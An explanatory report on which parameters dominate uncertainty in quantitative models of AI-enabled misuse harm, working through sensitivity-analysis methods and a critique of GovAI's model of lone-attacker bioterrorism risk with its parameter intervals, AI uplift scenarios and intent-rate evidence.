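# Which parameters dominate uncertainty in quantitative models of AI-enabled harm

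## How a misuse risk model works, and three meanings of "dominates"

A misuse risk model estimates how much harm, in deaths or dollars, to expect each year from deliberate attacks in which the attackers may have help from AI. The attack might be the release of a pathogen or a break-in at a company's network. Modellers estimate several quantities separately, such as the number of attackers and the damage one attack does, and then multiply them. They do this because the usual evidence about dangerous AI, a score on a test of hacking or laboratory knowledge, measures what a system can do but not who would use it or what would follow. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output.

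The estimates tend to span a very wide range. Good data on would-be attackers hardly exist, so modellers ask experts for ranges, and the uncertainty in each input carries through to the product. An estimate that runs from $3 million to $680 million a year is of little use by itself. It is more useful if we know which input makes it so wide, because that is the input to study next. But "which input dominates?" can mean at least three different things, and the answer for a single model can be different for each.

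### The formula, and where AI enters it

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a definition that safety engineers have long used. Risk is the frequency of some initiating event, times the probability that the whole chain of events runs to its end, times the harm at the end. For deliberate attacks these researchers, who work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, since AI might draw in new attackers and might also let existing ones work faster. The general formula is then

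$$H = A \times N \times P \times S$$

where $H$ is the expected yearly harm, $A$ the number of people or groups who attack in a given year, $N$ the attempt rate (attacks per attacker per year), $P$ the success probability of an attempt once begun, and $S$ the severity, meaning the harm from one successful attack.

Modellers split this product in different ways. Some write $A$ as the number of people capable of an attack times the intent rate, the share of them who would try in a given year. Murray and colleagues break $P$ into the steps of an attack and ask for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. The attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the terms are still multiplied, however many there are.

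The version of the model in which attackers make little or no use of AI is the baseline. AI uplift is the change from there, and it can enter as a multiplier on any of the four parameters:

$$H_{\text{AI}} = (u_A A)(u_N N)(u_P P)(u_S S)$$

A multiplier of 1 means AI makes no difference to that parameter. A multiplier below 1 means AI hinders the attackers, which can happen if they trust a tool that misleads them. The success probability cannot exceed 100%, so AI cannot double a probability that is already 60%.

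Dividing the second formula by the first cancels the baseline and leaves $u_A u_N u_P u_S$. A modeller can therefore be fairly sure that AI multiplies a risk by four or five without knowing the original risk to within a factor of a hundred. For a well-documented crime that AI has only begun to affect, the modeller may instead know the baseline well but not the multiplier.

An invented model makes the rest easier to follow. Its numbers describe no real threat.

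| Parameter | Baseline | AI multiplier | With AI | 90% interval with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 2 | 200 | 63 to 630 (10-fold) |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 to 4.2 (3-fold) |
| Success probability | 5% | 1.5 | 7.5% | 3.75% to 15% (4-fold) |
| Severity, in dollars | 1 million | 1.25 | 1.25 million | 125,000 to 12.5 million (100-fold) |
| Expected yearly harm, in dollars | 10 million | 4.5 | 45 million | 3 million to 680 million (230-fold) |

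The central values are medians. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so the modeller sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the interval and a 5% chance that it is above.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The interval in the last row is narrower than the 12,000-fold range that would come from multiplying the ends of the other four. The true harm would be near the bottom of that range only if there were unusually few attackers and they also made unusually few attempts, succeeded unusually rarely and did unusually little damage when they succeeded. That combination is rare if the parameters are independent.

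Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by drawing a random value for each parameter, with likely values coming up more often than unlikely ones, and multiplying the values to get one possible figure for yearly harm. It repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting figures form a distribution, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves the 90% interval. In the invented model, the top of that interval is about 230 times the bottom.

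In the simulations of Murray and colleagues, the spread in such a distribution reflects only how unsure the experts are of the right parameter values, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. It does not include random variation from year to year. For example, a model might put the average yearly harm from some catastrophe at 1,000 deaths because it expects 200,000 deaths once every two centuries. An interval of 300 to 3,000 around that average would not show how many people could die in a bad year.

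*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis, two things that many modellers confuse. Uncertainty analysis uses the simulation to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Sensitivity analysis then divides that uncertainty among the inputs. A paper that reports a wide interval includes an uncertainty analysis, but it may not include a sensitivity analysis.

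### Which parameter sets the level of risk?

One possible meaning of "dominates" is that a parameter has the most effect on how high the risk is. In a pure product, all four parameters tie in proportional terms, because doubling or halving any of them doubles or halves the harm.

Comparisons of absolute changes mostly reflect the choice of units. In the invented model, with AI, one more attacker adds $225,000 of expected harm a year, and one more percentage point of success probability adds $6 million. This doesn't show that success probability matters more, because one attacker and one percentage point are not comparable amounts. A meaningful comparison would need the cost of deterring one attacker and the cost of lowering the success probability by one point, which the formula doesn't include.

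Parameters do differ in their effect on the level in one respect, which depends on whether the modeller reports the median or the mean. The median harm in the example is 45 million dollars, but the mean is about 177 million, nearly four times higher, because a few draws with very high severity pull it up. Severity's wide interval alone multiplies the mean by about 2.7. The mean therefore depends heavily on how uncertain the experts felt, and two models with identical best guesses can have means that differ severalfold for that reason.

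### Which parameter accounts for the change caused by AI?

The aim here is to explain the rise from 10 million dollars to 45 million, which is difficult because the four multipliers act together. If AI only doubled the number of attackers, it would add 10 million dollars of harm, for a total of 20 million. If AI had already changed the other three parameters, bringing harm to 22.5 million, the same doubling would add 22.5 million. The amount of harm attributed to the doubling therefore depends on when in the calculation it happens.

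Shapley attribution, a method from game theory for sharing out the winnings of a team, removes the dependence on order by averaging over every possible order. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to the logarithm of the risk, and there the averaging turns out to be unnecessary. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so doubling the attackers adds $\ln 2$ whether it comes first or last. Each parameter's share is simply

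$$\phi_i = \frac{\ln u_i}{\sum_j |\ln u_j|}$$

The denominator uses absolute values, so the sizes of the shares add up to 100% even though a parameter that AI makes worse for the attackers gets a negative share.

For the invented model, the total change is $\ln 4.5$, or about 1.50. The number of attackers contributes $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which is 46% of the total. Success probability contributes 27%, severity 15% and the attempt rate 12%. The number of attackers therefore dominates if the question is what AI has changed.

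That calculation did not use the intervals. It would attribute 46% to the number of attackers whether experts knew that number exactly or disagreed about it by a factor of a million. Shapley attribution of this kind explains a difference between two central estimates. It cannot show which parameters are most uncertain, although readers could easily interpret a chart of percentages labelled "contribution to risk" that way.

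### Which parameter accounts for the uncertainty?

The simplest way to find out is one-at-a-time analysis, in which we hold three parameters at their medians, move the fourth from the low end of its interval to the high end, and measure how much the result changes. Moving severity raises yearly harm from $4.5 million to $450 million. Moving the number of attackers raises it from $14 million to $142 million, and the other two parameters have smaller effects.

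Saltelli and colleagues object to this method because it explores so little of what could happen. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, and every point it does reach lies within a sphere that fills about half the cube. The corresponding sphere fills about 31% of the space with four inputs, as here, and a quarter of one percent with ten. But the objection is much weaker for a pure product, because the logarithm of a product is a sum and they exempt linear models from the criticism. One-at-a-time analysis ranks the invented model's parameters correctly, but it does not show that the combined range is 230-fold, and it can mislead badly once a model contains thresholds or alternative routes to success.

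Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. Its best-known measures are the Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the output. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, give compact definitions. For an output $Y$ and an input $X_i$, the first-order index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

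which is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone discovered the true value of $X_i$. The total index is

$$T_i = 1 - S_{\sim i}$$

where $S_{\sim i}$ is the first-order index of all the other inputs taken as a group. It measures the fraction of the variance that would remain if everything except $X_i$ were known. When the inputs are independent, any gap between $T_i$ and $S_i$ comes from interactions, cases in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

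A product of four numbers is full of interactions, since an extra attacker matters far more when each success costs 12 million dollars than when it costs 125,000. Taking logarithms removes them all. The variance of $\ln H$ is then the sum of the four separate variances, $S_i$ equals $T_i$, and a much simpler measure becomes available. It is the log-variance share:

$$L_i = \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

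Here $w_i$ is the log-width of a parameter's interval, the logarithm of its high end divided by its low end. The formula assumes that the parameters are independent and log-normally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves. A 90% interval then always spans about 3.29 standard deviations of the logarithm, so the squared widths are proportional to the variances. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, pointed out that models of this sort can be worked out on a desk calculator, without simulation. The log-normal assumption suits quantities that are themselves products of many independent influences, but it is a poor fit for a probability close to 1.

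In base-10 logarithms, the four widths are 1 for attackers, 0.48 for attempts, 0.60 for success and 2 for severity. Their squares are 1, 0.23, 0.36 and 4, which add up to 5.59. Severity therefore accounts for 4/5.59 of the log variance, or about 72%, and attackers for 18%. Because the widths are squared, a 100-fold interval contributes four times as much as a 10-fold one, though it is only twice as wide on this scale.

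Severity therefore dominates the uncertainty, but AI affects it rather little and has its largest effect through the number of attackers. This distinction matters for decisions. A funder who paid for research that settled severity completely would shrink the 230-fold interval to about 18-fold, whereas settling the number of attackers would leave it at roughly 140-fold. A developer whose safeguards stopped AI from drawing in new attackers would halve the median risk, from $45 million to $22.5 million, but leave the proportional uncertainty unchanged.

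The choice of scale affects these numbers more than one might expect. The table compares the log-variance shares with Sobol indices calculated for harm in plain dollars.

| Parameter | Share of AI's effect | Log-variance share | First-order Sobol index, in dollars | Total Sobol index, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 46% | 18% | 4% | 41% |
| Attempts per attacker | 12% | 4% | 1% | 11% |
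| Success probability | 27% | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| Severity | 15% | 72% | 42% | 92% |

Severity ranks first on all three measures of uncertainty, but it can be said to explain 42%, 72% or 92% of the variance, depending on the measure. In dollars, the first-order indices add up to 49%, and interactions account for the rest of the variance. The total indices add up to well over 100% because they count each interaction more than once. For estimates that span orders of magnitude, the logarithmic version is usually more sensible, since the variance in dollars depends almost entirely on the most extreme draws.

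Borgonovo's delta avoids the choice of scale. It compares the whole distribution of the output with the distribution that remains once one input is known:

$$\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}_{X_i}\!\left[\int \left| f_Y(y) - f_{Y \mid X_i}(y) \right| dy\right]$$

The integral is the area between the two curves, averaged over the values $X_i$ might turn out to have. A delta of 0 means that learning $X_i$ would not change the distribution, and the maximum is 1. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, note that taking the logarithm of the output leaves delta unchanged but substantially changes what the Sobol indices mean. In the invented model, delta is about 0.44 for severity, 0.15 for attackers and under 0.1 for the other two. These values are not shares of a total, so they need not add up to 1. The ratio of severity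 to attackers is about 3 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 in the log-variance shares, so a chart of deltas will tend to make parameters look more equal than a chart of variance shares from the same model. The ranking can also change. When Francom and Nachtsheim applied several measures to a ten-input model of how materials deform under stress, the input ranked second by variance was third by delta.

SaferAI reports deltas for its nine cyber scenarios. GovAI instead reports intervals for its model of a lone attacker who causes an epidemic, and readers can calculate log-variance shares from them. Global analyses are scarce among misuse models, but not because they take too much computing time. In *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, Iooss and Lemaître (2014) estimate that finding one input's Sobol index to within 10% takes about ten thousand model runs, which is a heavy computing load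 for a climate simulation but takes only a moment for a model that multiplies four numbers.

### What the ranking depends on

All of these uncertainty measures take the experts' intervals as given. If the experts who estimated severity had been overconfident and given a 5-fold interval when a 100-fold one was right, attackers would account for 48% of the log variance and severity for 24%. The ranking would flip even though nothing in the world had changed. Hart and Gremaud cite earlier work in which different assumptions about the input distributions reordered the Sobol indices, and they propose a check that searches for the small distortion of the inputs that would shift the indices most. Saltelli and colleagues also warn that modellers may deliberately adjust the input ranges to make an embarrassingly wide result look presentable. The top-ranked parameter is the one about which the experts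 admitted the most ignorance, which may not be the one they know least about.

The ranking also depends on how the modeller divides the model into factors. If severity in the example were split into two independent factors with equal log-widths, such as the number of victims and the loss per victim, each would account for 36% of the log variance instead of severity's 72%, and severity would seem half as important. Modellers can correct for this by adding the factors' log-variance shares back together before comparing models, which is valid as long as the factors are independent.

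Often they are not, and correlation does more damage to the simple shares than anything else. With correlated inputs the variance of $\ln H$ gains an extra term for each pair:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln H) = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i \sigma_j$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of parameter $i$ and $\rho_{ij}$ the correlation between two such logarithms. Attackers and success probability are an obvious pair, since an attack that usually works will attract more people. A correlation of 0.5 between them would widen the invented model's interval from 230-fold to about 310-fold, and about a tenth of the variance would then belong to the pair jointly and to neither parameter alone. Attackers and severity might well go the other way, if a world with many attackers is mostly a world with many amateurs who do little damage each. A correlation of −0.5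 there would narrow the interval to about 80-fold. Severity's own variance would then be 111% of the total, which makes no sense as a share.

Statisticians address this with another method named after Shapley. Shapley effects divide the variance of the output, rather than a change in its level, among the inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) recommends them because they split the joint contribution of two correlated inputs between the two. However, someone must supply the correlations, and misuse models seldom contain any. Murray and colleagues partly account for correlation by drawing all the parameters in a given simulation run from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about every parameter, the run reflects that. They acknowledge that they do not model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success,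 although they expect more attackers where that chance is higher.

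## A lone attacker who causes an epidemic: GovAI's six-parameter model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly risk that a lone attacker deliberately starts an epidemic. "Lone" covers groups of up to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic means a contagious disease outbreak that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

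Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that researches the governance of advanced AI. He wanted to work out what the test results that AI companies publish imply about harm, such as how many more deaths to expect if a trial found that an AI system enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus. The model leaves out states, larger groups and non-contagious weapons, so he considers its results closer to a lower bound on total biological risk than to an estimate of it.

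For each group of potential attackers Righetti multiplies six parameters, and then adds up the groups:

$$H = \sum_g A_g \times L_g \times O_g \times R_g \times E \times D$$

Here $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who have the relevant education and enough money. $L_g$ is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory. $O_g$ is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding police notice. $R_g$ is the intent rate, where "trying" means at least a month of effort in a given year. $E$ is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and $D$ is severity, the number of deaths if it does. The model has no separate attempt rate, so a person who tries in a given year counts once.

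### Three populations and six parameters

Righetti divides people into three groups by education, because experts argue mainly about how much training an attacker would need. The groups are people with PhDs in laboratory ("wet-lab") biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with the money to try.

| Parameter (90% interval) | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
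|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000 to 400,000) | 20 million (10 to 40 million) | 200 million (100 to 400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5 to 50%) | 1% (0.1 to 4%) | 0.05% (0.005 to 0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% (40 to 100%) | 26% (10 to 70%) | 26% (10 to 70%) |
| Intent rate, per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03 to 3) | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) | 0.01 (0.003 to 0.3) |
| Chance of an epidemic after a release | 20% (10 to 40%) | same | same |
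| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | same | same |

The head counts have the best evidence. Righetti starts from American degree statistics, discounts older graduates whose skills may have faded, removes people who could not afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world population.

Laboratory success is harder to estimate, partly because it depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that 32% of those who put in one month would still be trying after three months, 16% after six and 8% after a year. He takes the chance of success at each stage from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Their median estimate of a STEM graduate's chance of success was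 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combined with the persistence figures, these chances give an overall success rate of about 1%, with people who last at least a year accounting for 63% of the successes. An AI system would therefore have to speed beginners up a great deal for them to succeed before most gave up.

The evidence on PhDs' chance of success conflicts. In an earlier assessment, 12 experts put the chance at 55 to 75% for highly skilled individuals, whereas the survey answers imply about 11% and error rates in other technical work suggest 13%. Righetti settles on 20%, with an interval of 5 to 50%. That interval may be too narrow, because it excludes the experts' entire range.

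The operational success rate applies only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. Several reviewers pointed out that such people would be unusually able or determined, and therefore more likely to succeed at the remaining steps too. Righetti accounted for this by using his judgement to raise his figures for the general population, instead of adding a formal correlation.

Righetti also mislabels this parameter. His summary tables describe it as the share of people who "would still be caught" or stopped, but in the text he uses the same numbers as success rates. They must be success rates, because he starts with 33,000 PhDs able to do the laboratory work and carries forward 22,000, which is 67%. The label would also mean that PhDs are twice as likely as beginners to be stopped, although he argues that PhDs have more plausible excuses for what they are doing. For STEM bachelors,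 the figure is 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. The first two are roughly the median and the mean of a log-normal distribution with the published interval, but the 50% matches neither.

Righetti based the intent rate on past plots, other rare violent crimes and the same survey, and he considers it especially hard to estimate. The chance of an epidemic also rests on judgement, much of it informed by private conversations with experts, which he does not detail because the subject is sensitive. He multiplies a 40% chance that at least one known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, and rounds the result up from 16% to 20%.

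The severity estimate is based on the history of natural pandemics. It ranges from 100,000 deaths (a large regional outbreak) to 10 million (a pandemic slightly smaller than COVID-19).

### The baseline

Righetti ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations. With little or no AI help, about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack (90% interval 23,000 to 405,000). The chance that one of them causes an epidemic is 0.15% a year (0.02 to 1.4%), or about once in 670 years. The resulting estimate is 2,000 deaths a year (146 to 35,000).

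Multiplying the central values does not reproduce these results, because some of those values are means and others are medians. For PhDs, 22,000 capable people times an intent rate of 0.3 per million gives an attack probability of 0.66% a year, but Righetti's figure is 0.35%. The 22,000 is close to a mean, while the 0.35% is a median. The midpoints of the intervals on a logarithmic scale are 20,000 people able to do the laboratory work, 63% operational success and 0.3 attempts per million, and their product is 0.38%, close to the published median. Likewise, the capable people in the three groups appear to add up to 171,000, not 89,000.

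The figure of 2,000 deaths a year is also a median, although Righetti calls it "expected deaths", a term that normally refers to the mean. For a roughly log-normal distribution with this interval, the mean would be about four times the median, near 8,000. A cost-benefit analysis would normally use the mean.

### What AI changes

Righetti describes two hypothetical future scenarios, both assuming no added safeguards. In the first scenario, access to AI in a randomised trial adds 10 percentage points to the share of people with STEM bachelor's degrees who can make a moderately difficult virus within three months, and in another study AI helps such people write attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. In the second, AI also helps identify a virus that a similar panel considers likely to be comparable to COVID-19.

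| Result (90% interval) | Baseline | First AI scenario | Second AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15 to 12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17 to 14.63%) |
| Deaths per year, median | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |

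In the first scenario, Righetti raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for STEM bachelors, from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. (The baseline for this last group is 0.05% in his detailed table and 0.1% in the scenario tables.) He also doubles the intent rate in the two less expert groups, since more people might try something that had become feasible. He leaves operational success unchanged. He had already raised that parameter because anyone who succeeded in the laboratory without AI must be exceptional. In this scenario AI helps attackers with planning but also lets less exceptional people succeed in the laboratory, and he assumes that these two effects cancel.

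He applies the trial's full 10 percentage points to attackers. That may be too high, because he estimates that only about a third of those who spend a month on the work would continue for the three months the trial allows.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with low intent rates. With his scenario values in the formula, PhDs account for about 74% of expected attacks in the baseline and 21% in the AI scenario, while the share from people with STEM bachelor's degrees rises from 19% to 60%.

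Most of this increase in risk comes from the higher laboratory success rates. Alone, they would multiply risk by 4.2, and the higher intent rates alone would multiply it by only 1.3, but the two changes together multiply it by 7. Shapley attribution on a logarithmic scale, averaged over both possible orders, assigns about 81% of the increase to laboratory success and 19% to intent. Righetti does not publish this breakdown, but it follows from his central values. In the second scenario, severity accounts for about five-sixths of the further rise from 14,000 to 52,000 deaths, measured on the same scale.

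The sevenfold increase is small compared with the uncertainty about the baseline, whose interval spans a factor of seventy. The AI scenario's central estimate of 1.05% a year lies inside that interval, so someone pessimistic about the world without AI already puts the risk there above Righetti's best guess for the world with AI. This overlap doesn't imply that AI might have no effect, because the two estimates share most of their uncertain inputs. The sevenfold increase could be right whether the risk rises from 0.02% to 0.14% or from 1% to 7%.

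But the seventyfold range matters a lot for a policy that depends on the absolute level. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year in the first scenario at about $100 billion. He concludes that this would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework, which refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. His range for the annual damage is $10 billion to $1 trillion.

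Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) were more reluctant to use numbers in this way in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They used the same structure of attempts times success times harm to translate companies' differing definitions of dangerous capability into common limits on expected harm. In cybersecurity, they produced illustrative figures with warnings about calibration. In biology, they judged the evidence too thin for any numerical limit and used the model only to identify what evidence was missing. Righetti's intervals give that judgement some support.

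### What makes the interval so wide

Righetti attributes the wide range of his results to the intent rate among PhDs and the tail of epidemic severity. He reports no sensitivity analysis to support this, but his published intervals allow a check. The table applies the log-variance formula to the PhD group to estimate each parameter's share of the log-variance. Righetti did not calculate these shares, which assume that the parameters are independent and log-normal.

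| Parameter, for PhDs | 90% interval | Width | Log-variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do the laboratory work | 4,000 to 100,000 | 25-fold | 19% |
| Operational success | 40 to 100% | 2.5-fold | 2% |
| Intent rate, per million per year | 0.03 to 3 | 100-fold | 38% |
| Chance of an epidemic after a release | 10 to 40% | 4-fold | 3% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 0.1 to 10 million | 100-fold | 38% |

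On these figures, Righetti is right about both parameters, which tie for the largest share of the log variance and together account for about three-quarters of it. The calculation also reproduces one of his published results. Combining the first three rows gives an interval for the yearly chance that a PhD attacks, with an upper end about 300 times the lower end. His simulation gave 0.02% to 6%, which is the same ratio.

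The match suggests that the simulation treated these parameters as independent, but there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that people who expect to succeed are more likely to try, and he mentions formally linking laboratory success to intent as future work. A correlation of 0.5 between the number of able PhDs and their intent rate would widen the attack interval from 300-fold to about 970-fold.

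The first row combines the number of PhDs with their laboratory success rate. Each has a tenfold interval, so the success rate alone accounts for a little under 10% of the log variance. Laboratory trials of AI systems would help to measure this rate, which is responsible for most of the increase in the first AI scenario. But knowing the success rate exactly would only narrow the PhDs' interval for yearly deaths from about 1,700-fold to 1,200-fold, whereas knowing the intent rate exactly would narrow it to 350-fold.

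The 3% share for the chance of an epidemic is questionable. When Williams and colleagues asked whether a design capable of causing an epidemic already exists, experts and superforecasters each split into two clusters at opposite ends of the range. Righetti gave the survey little weight, partly because some respondents seem to have misread the question, and chose an interval whose high end is only four times its low end. If the low end were 1% instead of 10%, this parameter's share would be 20%.

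The simulation seems to have used a narrower distribution for severity than the one in the tables. Combining the 70-fold interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic with a 100-fold interval for severity should give an interval of about 530-fold for yearly deaths, but the published interval, 146 to 35,000, is only 240-fold. The discrepancy is larger in the second AI scenario, where severity runs from 100,000 to 100 million deaths, a 1,000-fold interval, but the interval for yearly deaths is about 250-fold. Multiplying severity by other independent uncertain quantities should make the interval wider than 1,000-fold.

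Righetti may have capped the largest epidemics. He discusses that option in his instructions to reviewers, because an uncapped log-normal distribution can put too much weight on pandemics that kill 100 million people. The published baseline implies that the severity interval in the simulation was probably nearer 30-fold than 100-fold. With that width, severity's share of the uncertainty in the PhD calculation falls to about a quarter, and the intent rate's share rises to 46%.

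The severity interval describes how much epidemics differ in size, but the interval for a yearly average should reflect only uncertainty about the mean size. Righetti compares several estimates of that mean from historical data. Leaving aside one outlier, they range from 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, or from 0.4 million to 1.1 million if pandemics with over 100 million deaths are excluded. If we treat the full range of 0.4 to 4.5 million as a 90% interval, severity accounts for only 15% of the log variance and intent for 53%. The intent rate therefore ranks first or joint first under every reading, while severity's rank depends on how the modeller treats the tail.

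The analysis so far covers only PhDs. Their attack interval spans a factor of 300, while the interval for all three groups together is 0.1 to 8% a year, a factor of 80. Adding groups narrows the proportional uncertainty because an overestimate for one can offset an underestimate for another. Some of that narrowing may not be real here, because Righetti judged the groups' intent rates from overlapping historical evidence. If his estimate is too low for one group, it is probably too low for the others. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the combined interval would be at least as wide as the one for PhDs.

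### Changing one parameter, then two

Righetti also ran an analysis closer to a sensitivity analysis. He sorted 100 million simulations by the laboratory success rate of people with STEM bachelor's degrees and checked how yearly deaths changed with that rate, while the other parameters kept their usual distributions. At a 10% success rate, the median was still under 10,000 deaths a year. When he did the same with the group's intent rate, deaths stayed below 33,000 at a rate of 1 per million, about 33 times the central estimate.

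He then varied both at once, using a billion simulations. With 10% laboratory success and an intent rate of 1 per million, yearly deaths exceeded 100,000.

At the model's central values, STEM bachelors account for only about a fifth of expected attacks. Multiplying their success rate by ten raises total risk about 2.7-fold, because the other groups' contribution does not change. Multiplying their intent rate by 33 raises it about sevenfold. Doing both multiplies their contribution by more than 300, so that they account for nearly all the risk. The total then rises about 65-fold, more than three times the product of the two separate effects. Because Righetti's model is a sum of three products, some interactions remain even on a logarithmic scale.

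Righetti concludes that an analysis that lets AI raise capability but ignores its effect on motivation could greatly underestimate the risk. This is a sound argument about what AI might change, but it is weaker as evidence about what makes the present estimate uncertain. Both end points of the runs, 10% and 1 per million, are well above the 90% intervals for STEM bachelors, which stop at 4% and 0.3 per million. The runs also leave out PhD intent and severity, the two inputs that Righetti himself considers responsible for the width of the estimate's range. He fairly presents the runs as a basis for future sensitivity analyses.

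### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to fill in the model. He chose experts whose published work showed a range of views, and a research group recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their earlier answers. He advised participants to spend about five hours on the task, and paid experts $1,000 and superforecasters $400. They read a draft of his reasoning, gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for each parameter, saw the estimate these implied, and then gave a final estimate, which could differ from the model's. They could revise their answers after seeing a summary of one another's answers and reasons.

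The reviewers' median answers were close to his. For the baseline, they gave a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic (0.01 to 1%) and 2,000 deaths a year (100 to 68,000). For the first AI scenario, they gave 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3%) and 8,000 deaths (550 to 250,000). This agreement is only weak confirmation, since the reviewers had read his figures and arguments first. The survey by Williams and colleagues is more independent because its respondents had not seen his estimates. Its most comparable answers were 0.3% without the AI advance and about 2% with it, although those totals include laboratory accidents.

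Reviewers within each group disagreed with one another much more than the median expert differed from the median superforecaster, so professional background explains little of the disagreement. For some parameters, one person's entire 90% interval lay above another's. On intent, four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, and two argued the opposite. Righetti's central estimate for intent is ten times higher for PhDs than for people with STEM bachelor's degrees.

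The reviewers also questioned the model's structure. One reviewer could not separate operational from laboratory success because the two were "too intertwined". Both groups of reviewers thought the chance of an epidemic should differ between PhDs and beginners, whereas Righetti used a single value. Some expected a trained biologist to cause 100 to 1,000 times as many deaths as a STEM graduate. If they are right, severity is correlated with the type of attacker, and a model that uses the same severity distribution for every type understates how much of the risk comes from experts.

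Righetti observed that the reviewers' uncertainty grew with each stage of the model. Their typical interval spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths. Comparing the last two stages gives a rough idea of how much uncertainty severity adds. In Righetti's own baseline, severity contributes about 40% of the log variance in yearly deaths across all groups, and everything that determines the chance of an epidemic contributes the other 60%. The split is about even for the eleven reviewers together, but severity contributes nearly 70% for the six experts alone, whose interval for yearly deaths ran from 58 to 237,000. These figures are only approximate because they come from medians of separate answers, but they suggest that the experts were less sure than Righetti of how bad an engineered epidemic would be.

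## How often anyone would try: estimating intent to cause mass harm

The intent rate, or how many people would want to use a virus to cause harm, contributes at least as much to the width of the GovAI estimate as any other parameter. Laboratory trials can measure how many people are able to make a virus, but not intent. No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic, so Righetti infers the rate from four kinds of indirect evidence.

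| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Past attempts with unconventional weapons | about 0.01, for STEM bachelors | a fair guide, since errors in both directions roughly cancel |
| Other rare violence | about 0.1 | a fair guide |
| Extremist beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | a lower bound |
| Forecasting survey | 1 to 100 for PhDs, 0.01 to 100 for STEM bachelors | an upper bound |

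The lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of five million.

### Plots, killings, beliefs and guesses

A database of plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins from 1993 to 2024. At least half of those with a known education level had a degree. That makes six or seven people out of about 21 million over 30 years, or one per 100 million person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year).

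But few of these plotters wanted an epidemic. Rose Hadshar, who compiled a second database for the project, looked for past plotters who would plausibly have pursued an epidemic pathogen if they could have made one. She found one strong case since 1970, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones. She counted the seven together as about 2.5 cases, which gives a rate near 0.002. All seven were groups, and Righetti's definition of a lone attacker explicitly excludes Aum Shinrikyo.

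The second method uses violence that is easier to count. These rates come from his appendix, converted to a common unit.

| Event | Rate per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots who deliberately crash (per million pilots) | 0.3 |
| Serial killers in the US, 1980s peak and early 2010s | 0.3 and 0.05 |
| Mass shootings in the US, all | 0.08 |
| Mass shootings in the US, public places only | 0.015 |
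| Plots to assassinate a US president | 0.0025 |

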